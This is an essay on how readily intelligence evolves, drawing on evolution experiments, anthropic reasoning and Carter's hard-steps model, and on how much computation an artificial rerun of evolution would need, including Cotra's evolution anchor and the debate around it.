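The longest laboratory replay of evolution began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral cell line. Each day, researchers move 1 percent of every population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can later revive. The populations had reached 82,000 generations by September 2025, when the experiment returned to Michigan State University after three years in Texas, according to the university's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

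The 12 populations have mostly evolved in similar ways. All of them evolved larger cells, faster growth and much higher fitness. Beneficial mutations occurred in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same DNA letter. In a side experiment, researchers took bacteria from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first, but after another 1,000 generations selection had made it similar, largely erasing the effects of their separate histories.

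The exception was one flask in which, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria began to feed on citrate. *E. coli* normally can't do this when oxygen is present. The medium contains about 12 times as much citrate as glucose, a leftover from a recipe written in 1950 for another purpose. The bacteria's descendants got better at using citrate and multiplied until the flask was visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations has evolved this ability.

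Zachary Blount, working with Lenski, tested whether citrate use came from a rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. He revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and reran their evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again in only a few replays, all of which started from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve, although selection could not have favoured them for that reason.

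Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different periods of the experiment. In the original ancestor it raised fitness by about 1 percent, which was barely measurable. Many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, so bacteria carrying those would have outcompeted any early citrate users. By generation 10,000, the lineage had changed so much that the citrate mutation was harmful, and it remained harmful until at least generation 20,000. By generation 29,000, further mutations had made it beneficial again, by about 2.4 percent, and growth on glucose was improving more slowly, so weak citrate users could finally survive long enough to improve.

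The first step was therefore a stepping stone, an intermediate form that leads to a later one, and it was available from the first day. For most of 15 years, selection favored other changes because they brought quicker gains. Slight improvements in learning or planning might fail to spread for the same reason, even where each does some good.

Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde dispute that contingency played any role in the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment. When their group gave *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. They appeared within a week or two when the group kept Lenski's medium but moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) adds that Lenski's strain has a broken gene that makes full citrate use harder to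 evolve. Minnich and Hovde think that with the common K12 strain, all 12 flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly.

Leon and colleagues had already answered part of this. Even a weak ability to use citrate helps starving bacteria, and starvation removes the competition from glucose specialists that held the innovation back. The broken gene also supports Gould more than Minnich and Hovde allow. If five missing DNA letters in the founding strain delayed the innovation from weeks to 15 years, the outcome depended heavily on an accident of history. Minnich and Hovde's experiments do show that the right conditions can make a rare innovation routine, but they knew which food to offer, and nobody knows which conditions would do the same for general intelligence.

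In a different reply, Conway Morris accepts that the contingency in Lenski's flask was real but calls it "of only parochial relevance", since the ability to use citrate has arisen many times across life. Most other microbes have it, and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire it by taking up small rings of DNA called plasmids. This is a fair point about citrate, but it doesn't apply to human-level intelligence, which no other lineage has evolved.

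### Guppies bred for larger brains

A team led by Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm, then at Uppsala University, tried selecting directly for brain size in guppies, small tropical fish that breed quickly. The researchers had to dissect a fish to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first, according to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*. They then killed the parents, weighed their brains and compared them with the size expected for their body length. Offspring of the parents with the largest brains founded the next generation of the large-brained lines, and offspring of those with the smallest founded the small-brained lines. The team did this three times, starting with 75 pairs each time.

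Relative brain size differed between the large-brained and small-brained lines of fish by 9 percent after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. After five generations the difference was 15.4 percent, and the large-brained fish also had about 12 percent more neurons.

Larger brains brought guppies some benefits. Large-brained females did better in a learning task. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the interpretation of this result, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014) that large-brained males were quicker to learn their way through a maze to a female. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no link between brain size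 and how the fish learned in a test that repeatedly swapped the rewarded and unrewarded options. When researchers exposed guppies to a predator, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference for males.

However, the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, which describes the predator test, cites the breeding experiment as evidence that brains compete for resources with other tissues that use a lot of energy.

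Two generations are too short for many new mutations, so most of the genetic variation for larger brains must already have been present in the wild guppies from which the lines descended. Natural selection could have used that variation but had not, apparently because the benefits of a still larger brain didn't outweigh its disadvantages in that river. Laboratory fish get regular meals, which probably makes a large brain easier to sustain than it would be in the wild.

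### Why a bigger brain often doesn't pay

The most direct disadvantage of a larger brain is the energy it uses. An adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. The brain can't be switched off when food is scarce, so an animal with a larger one may starve first. The introduction to *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* says that brain tissue requires a lot of energy and grows slowly, so having more of it is an advantage only where selection for what the brain can do is strong enough.

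Slow growth matters because a young animal can die before it breeds. Suppose that half of all juveniles die each year and that a better brain takes one extra year to mature. Only half as many animals then live to breed, so each survivor must have twice as many young to make up for the loss. If only 5 percent of juveniles die each year, each survivor needs only about 5 percent more young. A brain that is well worth the extra year in a safe place can therefore be a severe disadvantage in a dangerous one.

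Death rates also limit what an animal gains from learning. A skill that takes a year to learn is very useful to an animal with thirty years left to live, but almost useless to one with a few months left. The shorter-lived animal does better with inherited reflexes, which take fewer resources and work from birth. This helps explain why so many successful animals have small brains. It also suggests that intelligence should evolve mainly in long-lived species that have few predators and can sustain a long childhood, as elephants do.

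Octopuses don't fit this pattern, because they are among the cleverest invertebrates even though most live only a year or two, grow up without parental care and have many predators. A short life evidently doesn't prevent a large, flexible nervous system from evolving. But it does limit what an octopus can do with one, because mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, and the young have to learn everything for themselves.

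## What our own existence can and cannot tell us

The animal record is fairly good evidence of how readily cleverness evolves, because people would be here to study evolution whether or not octopuses, for example, had become clever. Human intelligence is much weaker evidence, because only a planet where intelligence has evolved has anyone to study its history. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions.

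Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by echoes. The fact that both evolved on Earth doesn't show that they are about equally hard to evolve. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find none, but we would find intelligence in ourselves even if it were extremely hard to evolve.

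Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with two scenarios. In the non-hard scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve them. In the hard scenario, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life evolves such brains. Anyone trying to rerun evolution on a computer would then have to simulate a hopeless number of failures. Yet in both scenarios, every civilisation that evolves finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

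The hard scenario needs a very large universe. If only 10²⁴ planets existed, then under this scenario almost certainly none of them would have observers, so our existence would be strong evidence against it. But under some cosmological theories the universe is infinite or exceedingly large, and in a large enough universe even a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ event happens somewhere.

### God's coin toss

Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main positions with an example. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, and on tails a thousand, each alone in a numbered room. You know this setup, and the number on your door is 10 or lower. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

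The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Here that is everyone in a room. On heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. On tails, your chance was 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you learn your room number you should think tails a hundred times as probable as heads. The room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, and the two effects cancel. Ten people see what you see whichever way the coin falls, so the probability of heads is

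(1/2 × 10) / (1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 10) = 1/2

In the case of evolution, planets take the place of the rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, everyone in the class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, in both scenarios. Observing that we evolved is therefore equally probable in either scenario and doesn't favor one over the other. Finding sonar on our planet, by contrast, can be evidence of how common it is. If sonar exists on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, finding it on ours makes the second possibility a hundred times more probable relative to the first.

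Adding the Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the non-hard scenario, because that scenario produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. If you start with even odds and biologists then find evidence favouring the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against the hard scenario are still 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1, and no fossil or experiment could plausibly reverse them.

Shulman and Bostrom add two qualifications. First, if intelligence always arose quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours or in a galaxy that looks empty. The assumption therefore favours fairly easy evolution over extremely easy evolution. Second, if advanced civilisations simulate huge numbers of people like us, the number of observers depends mainly on how much of the universe's resources those civilisations control. Intelligence could then be some orders of magnitude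 rarer than once per solar system without much reducing the number of observers.

### Why neither assumption settles it

Critics think the Self-Indication Assumption justifies too much confidence in theories that imply many observers. In Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Most people feel the physicists should run the experiment anyway.

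The same reasoning applies to real scientific questions, such as whether life can spread between stars. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, argues that we probably live in a universe where it can, because such a universe would have perhaps a billion times more civilisations. The difficulty is worse with infinities, because under the Self-Indication Assumption, anyone who gives a universe with infinitely many observers like us any probability above zero must become certain of it.

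But the Self-Sampling Assumption has problems of its own. Its answers depend on the reference class, and philosophers don't agree on how to choose one. If you count only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads falls from 100/101 back to 1/2. The assumption also leads to the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Several philosophers adopted the Self-Indication Assumption to avoid that conclusion.

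Extreme confidence is hard to justify while this dispute continues. Someone who thinks each position equally likely, and who starts with even odds between the scenarios, should still give the hard scenario a probability of about one quarter. A committed believer in the Self-Indication Assumption needs no further evidence, but everyone else has to look at the details of Earth's history, especially how long evolution took.

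### Carter's argument from timing

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) treated the late appearance of humans in Earth's habitable period as a clue. Let t be the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever, and let T be the time the planet actually stays habitable. Carter thought that t, which is determined by biology, was unrelated to T, which is determined by the star, so it would be a coincidence if they were similar.

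That leaves two likely possibilities. If t is much shorter than T, observers usually appear early, so we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. If t is much longer than T, most planets become uninhabitable before any observers evolve. On the few planets where observers do evolve, their arrival times are spread over the available time, often toward its end. Since we arrived late, Carter preferred the second possibility and concluded that intelligent life is rare.

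*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) supports the premise about coincidence with a list of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives. Only 38 of them, or 1.3 percent, are within a factor of ten of the Earth's orbital period (between a tenth of a year and ten years). This is a reasonable argument about unrelated timescales, but it can't show that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the planet's habitable period.

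### How the hard steps are spaced

Carter proposed that the route to intelligence contains one or more hard steps, transitions that would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose that n of them must happen in order, and that on some lucky planet all of them happen within the period T. Each step is so improbable that, on the planets where it does happen, no moment is much more likely than another. The successful histories therefore look like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and none has any reason to be longer on average than the others. The average gap between steps, and the average time left after the last one, is therefore

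T / (n + 1)

The difficulty of the individual steps doesn't appear in this formula. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about people who succeed. In one successful run, the locks took about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three look alike, and a lock with an average time of a million years would look much the same.

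For Earth, take T as 5.5 billion years with 1 billion left. Setting 5.5/(n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5, so the best guess is four or five hard steps. The chance that the last of n steps comes at least a billion years before the end is (4.5/5.5)ⁿ:

| Hard steps | Average gap (billion years) | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
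| 10 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 2 in a billion |

Our arrival time practically rules out a history with a hundred hard steps, because with that many we would almost certainly have arrived much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. Smaller numbers are difficult to tell apart. Our arrival time is only about 2.2 times as probable with five hard steps as with one, which is weak evidence for a claim as specific as five steps.

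The estimate also depends on when Earth becomes uninhabitable. Carter first assumed that life could continue until the Sun ran short of hydrogen, about 5 billion years from now, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced this to about 1 billion years, because the Sun is growing brighter. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter therefore raised the number of steps to five, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), sexual reproduction, large animals and humans. He warned against taking the best fit too seriously, since individual gaps between steps can easily differ from the average by as much as the average itself.

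Even the first candidate, the origin of life, may have been easy. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) notes that the oldest fossil evidence of life is 3.7 billion years old, at most 700 million years after the oceans formed. This evidence is biased too. If evolution needs about 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to observers, and Earth has 0.9 billion years left, life that began less than 2.8 billion years ago could not have produced observers in time. The paper allows for this bias and still finds strong evidence for a quick start over a slow one. If life did begin easily, the later candidates could still have been hard.

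### What timing says about the human step

The formula is more informative about our recent ancestry. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last has just happened. The other four are then spread at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 4 × 6/4,500, or 0.5 percent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step.

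The timing doesn't show that the evolution of an ape's brain into a human one involved no hard steps and so required only enlargement. The last hard step could have been the human one, and if so, the model sets no limit on how improbable it was. Timing is evidence against a long series of lucky accidents, but the hard scenario needs only one that is improbable enough.

The model can also miss evolutionary dead ends. Suppose that animals on most planets quickly evolve nervous systems, but usually of a kind that cannot develop human-level intelligence, and that the first kind to appear prevents others from evolving. Such intelligence would then be rare, but it would not have taken unusually long on the planets where it did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this gap. It matters because crows, octopuses and humans all inherited their nerve cells from the same early animals, so all three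 lineages would have benefited if those cells were an unusually lucky design.

### A planet that was not ready

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could think of no reason for it to have taken so long on Earth. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it took so long because Earth could not have supported people for most of its history.

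Their main example is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of the oxygen in today's air, and open fires need about 88 percent. Earth's atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Oxygen settled near its modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Eukaryotes and animals need much less oxygen than we do, but they too probably had to wait for the first rise. Macalady told Popular Science, in *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, that humans "arrived on time".

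Mills and colleagues also question the usual reason for calling a step hard, that it happened only once. The five candidate hard steps they consider are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The first lineage to make such a change may have prevented others from repeating it, either by outcompeting them or by altering the planet. Photosynthesis, for instance, added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun. Humans may also have prevented a repeat by driving other hominins to extinction.

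Other origins may have left no trace. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic structures more than a billion years ago by taking in bacteria, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done much the same with different bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebas had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second case.

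These arguments make uniqueness a poor measure of difficulty, but they don't show that any of the steps was easy. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved Carter's model, and they grant that their candidates are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart, as supporters of the model expect. This spacing is weaker support than it seems, because points placed at random on a line are usually spaced much less evenly, and some researchers used even spacing as a criterion when choosing candidates.

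The oxygen argument also changes what we can infer from our arrival time. If people could have lived on Earth only during the last 0.4 billion years and the next 1 billion, we appeared less than a third of the way through that window. With a single hard step inside the window, the chance of arriving so early is 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent. Our timing is therefore compatible with a hard step, though an easy step would fit it at least as well. Mills and colleagues have done more to weaken Carter's case that intelligence is rare than to show that it is common.

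They also leave part of the coincidence unexplained. If geology and microbes determined when oxygen rose, and the Sun determines when Earth becomes too hot, it is still odd that the two dates are so close on a scale of billions of years. Mills and colleagues think that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time, and that it could perhaps happen faster on other planets. They accept that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, a version of Carter's model with geological hard steps would still hold.

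### Replies to the reassessment

Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and builds them into Carter's model (*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, 2025). About half a billion years passed between the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise of oxygen, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and the spread of large animals. These delays took time but were not improbable, so they leave less time for hard steps. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of delay from the 5.5 billion in the earlier example leaves 4 billion, and 4/(n + 1) = 1 gives n = 3. Watson estimates two or three hard steps, with photosynthesis and eukaryotes as leading candidates.

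Watson argues that hard steps are also the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues reply that astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the possible range of signals, so finding none is not yet surprising.

*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes Australian microfossils that may be eukaryotes from near the time when oxygen first rose. They are some hundreds of millions of years older than previous finds of the same types. If complex cells appeared as soon as conditions allowed, they look less like a hard step, and Watson admits some doubt on this point. The paper also reports a model in which the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer oxygen takes to build up. The date of oxygen's rise would then depend less on when one lucky innovation occurred and more on the planet's chemistry,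 as Mills and colleagues suppose.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides have been looking at the wrong steps. They propose that the difficult steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, close to the two that Carter first suggested. A genetic code is useless without molecular machinery to read it, but the instructions for building that machinery are written in the code. The code and the machinery must also stay matched despite errors. The researchers also think that language posed a similar problem, and that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through either transition.

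Prokopenko and colleagues' proposal would place a hard step within the human lineage, which the timing evidence allows. It also resembles the parity problem, in which selection cannot favor the parts until they work together. But they present it as a conjecture and do not estimate how often populations fail at this step. Language would be a much smaller obstacle if it began with a few useful signals and grew gradually.

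### Looking at other planets

Astronomers may be able to test some of these claims by measuring the gases in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If the origin of life is hard, few Earth-like planets should show any sign of life. If life starts easily but photosynthesis is hard, many should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, with methane but almost no oxygen. Watson thinks astronomers may find such planets, but probably none with an oxygen-rich atmosphere produced by life. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect both kinds of atmosphere to be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets.

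Finding several planets with oxygen produced by life would therefore be strong evidence against Watson's version of the model, while finding many old planets with life but no oxygen would be evidence against the alternative. On Earth, researchers can look for traces of repeated origins in fossils and genomes, and can determine more exactly which conditions each step required.

None of these observations would show how often animals go on to evolve human-level intelligence. To learn that, astronomers would need to detect technology, which Mills and colleagues expect to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if no step is hard. Finding none would be harder to interpret, since a planet may show no signs of technology either because intelligence never evolved there or because its civilisation did not last.

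## How much computation a rerun of evolution would take

If a second run of evolution under conditions like Earth's would probably produce something as intelligent as people, an engineer could get general intelligence without understanding it, by copying the process on a computer. Whether this is practical depends on how much arithmetic it takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOPS is the number of such operations per second.

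### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began their estimate with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. They left out the billions of years before that because an engineer has electricity and doesn't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. They counted neurons instead of animals because testing the candidates is usually the part of artificial evolution that takes the most computation, and here a test means running a brain.

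About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly, together they have 10²⁴. This estimate is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom added a factor of ten for all other animals, which brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add very little, because the fewer than 10⁷ people alive before agriculture had under 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

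The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. To fit a billion years into one year of computing, the machine must also run a billion times faster than life, so the required speed is

10²⁵ neurons × FLOPS per neuron × 10⁹

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so multiplying the required speed by that number gives the total computation. A longer deadline would lower the required speed but leave the total unchanged.

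| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic, with each neuron in many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a thousand times too small. It would mean that each neuron needs only about one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps they applied the reduction for the abstract models twice.

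The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10³¹ FLOPS would take a century and reaching 10³⁴ would take 120 years.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

An influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), used a similar sum to help estimate when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used six yardsticks, or anchors, such as the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. The largest was the evolution anchor, which covers all the computation in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

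Cotra took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time and that each performed about 10,000 FLOPS, a little more than one operation per second for each of the 7,500 or so synapses in a well-studied species. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

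Leaving out larger animals makes a fairly small difference. At 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, the 7 billion people in Cotra's estimate perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPS, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵. The human population was also far smaller for most of human history.

Cotra's figure is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, but this is partly a coincidence. She assumed far fewer neurons, since a nematode has only a few hundred, but more computation per neuron than the most abstract models use. With the very simple single-neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is about 3,000 times larger than hers.

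Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, used the energy Earth receives from the Sun to estimate an upper bound on this computation. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP by assuming the energy efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP by assuming that of the whole body. These bounds are hard to reproduce from sunlight alone. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and if a 20-watt brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS, that much power could support about 10⁴⁷ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt presumably counted only a small part of this energy, so their bounds are weak evidence that Cotra's estimate is too high.

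### The largest training runs so far

The largest known training run, for the 2025 language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOPS, the animals of the past performed that much computation every 50 seconds. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large as Grok 4's training run.

Developers do not always disclose the size of their training runs, and Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent models are uncertain. Some runs in 2026 may have been considerably larger than Grok 4's, but even a run ten times larger would leave a gap of more than 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

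Even the largest data centre at the end of 2025 would need almost 20 trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that it could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, and GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would match the evolution anchor about 20 years after Grok 4. But part of the growth comes from higher spending, which can't keep multiplying for another two decades.

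### What an engineer could leave out

Natural selection was a wasteful way to get intelligence, because most of it acted on other things. Shulman and Bostrom mention the contest between immune systems and parasites, and selection against lethal mutations each time they recur. An engineer could leave out the parasites and the lethal mutations. Populations could also be much smaller. Cotra points out that the number of worms depends on how many the environment can support, not on how many are needed to evolve a brain.

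Larger savings might come from selecting for intelligence directly. In the wild, a clever animal can die in a flood before it breeds, so a slight mental advantage may take many generations to spread. A designer could instead give the animals increasingly difficult problems and breed from those that solve them.

The tests could also be much shorter than a lifetime. Testing an insect for one minute instead of simulating a 30-day life would cut the computation by a factor of 43,200. However, a short test may not detect the ability to learn over months or years. Cotra thought this ability might be essential, and that evolution may have needed generations several years long to select for it.

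Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would total 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much of past selection favoured intelligence, or how well a test that takes little computation would predict what a brain could later become. The uncertainties also multiply, so four independent savings that each cut the computation by a factor of between ten and a million could together cut it by 4 to 24 orders of magnitude.

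Whether the project is possible depends on how far the computation can be reduced. With a very simple neuron model, the total is 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Cutting that by 5 orders of magnitude would leave a computation about 6 trillion times the size of Grok 4's training run, and cutting it by 10 would leave one 60 million times that size. If it were cut by 25, a single graphics card running at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS could finish in about 17 hours.

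### Paying for the world as well

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere (2022) objected that neurons respond to an environment, so a computer has to simulate the environment too. Even AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, needed a simulated board. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated environment would have to be. His examples ranged from the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, to a model of the atmosphere alone, which runs on a supercomputer of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

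Either of these would add almost nothing to the 10²⁵ FLOPS that Cotra estimates for the brains. The environment would need far more computation if it had to be finely detailed around every animal. If each of 10²¹ worms required as much computing as one game of Minecraft, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the brains. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one commenter doubted that the worms mattered much and proposed one graphics card for each human-sized creature. Ten billion such cards would increase Cotra's figure by only about half, and the commenter thought a more efficient simulation might reduce the computation by another six orders of magnitude.

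Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating physics down to the smallest particles would be hopeless, but they doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They suggest an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. They also consider giving the evolving brains robot bodies, since the real world needs no simulation. But robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

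Failed runs could also add to the computation needed. If only one in a million planets with life produces human-level intelligence, an engineer should expect to need about a million runs, which adds six orders of magnitude. In the scenario where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, no plausible saving would make the search feasible. Stopping unpromising runs early would reduce the computation, but the engineer would have to recognise them, perhaps while the most advanced animal was still a worm.

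### The savings depend on a test for intelligence

An engineer can reduce the computation without defining intelligence by removing parasites, simplifying the neurons or shrinking the population. The process is still evolution without a goal, because what persists depends only on survival. These changes have their own risks, since competition with parasites might have mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

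Direct selection, short trials and early stopping each require a score that can distinguish promising brains from unpromising ones, even among the first simple nervous systems. Nobody has such a score for general intelligence. To make evolution computationally feasible with these methods, an engineer would have to specify a good part of a mind, which is the work evolution was chosen to avoid.

A rerun without such a test would therefore take closer to the full amount of computation. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reasonable central figure for the brains alone if worm-like animals and neuron models that need little computation are good enough, but the true figure could easily be several orders of magnitude higher.

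### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2021 that figures like these are useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that general intelligence will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. He thought engineers and evolution would differ in how they use computation as much as chips and brains differ in how they use energy. He also thought that an estimate based on evolution was bound to be too high, because the method appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind, and engineers would learn ways that needed less computation.

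Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had mainly been looking for a rough upper limit on the computation needed. If people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, they should need no more of it, and finding a method that needs less would only make AI arrive sooner. Karnofsky agreed that the amount of computation evolution used is a poor best guess for what AI will need, but thought it still had some relevance. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent, and put the chance that AI would need even more computation at about 10 percent.

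A commenter on Karnofsky's reply objected that evolution and human research might not arrive at the same designs, so the computation evolution used need not be an upper limit on what research would need. The commenter granted that a complete rerun would set such a limit, but only if we knew how much detail to simulate, and thought the limit would be too high to matter for forecasts. Karnofsky replied that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century.

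That probability depends on much better algorithms and much cheaper computing. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that Cotra allowed better algorithms to reduce the computation needed for the evolution route to as little as 0.001 percent of its 2020 level, or 10³⁶ FLOP. She also allowed computing to become a million times cheaper and spending on one project to reach 1 percent of the US economy. In 2020 a million dollars bought about 10²³ FLOP, so two trillion dollars at the lower price would buy 2 × 10³⁵, about a fifth of the 10³⁶ FLOP needed.

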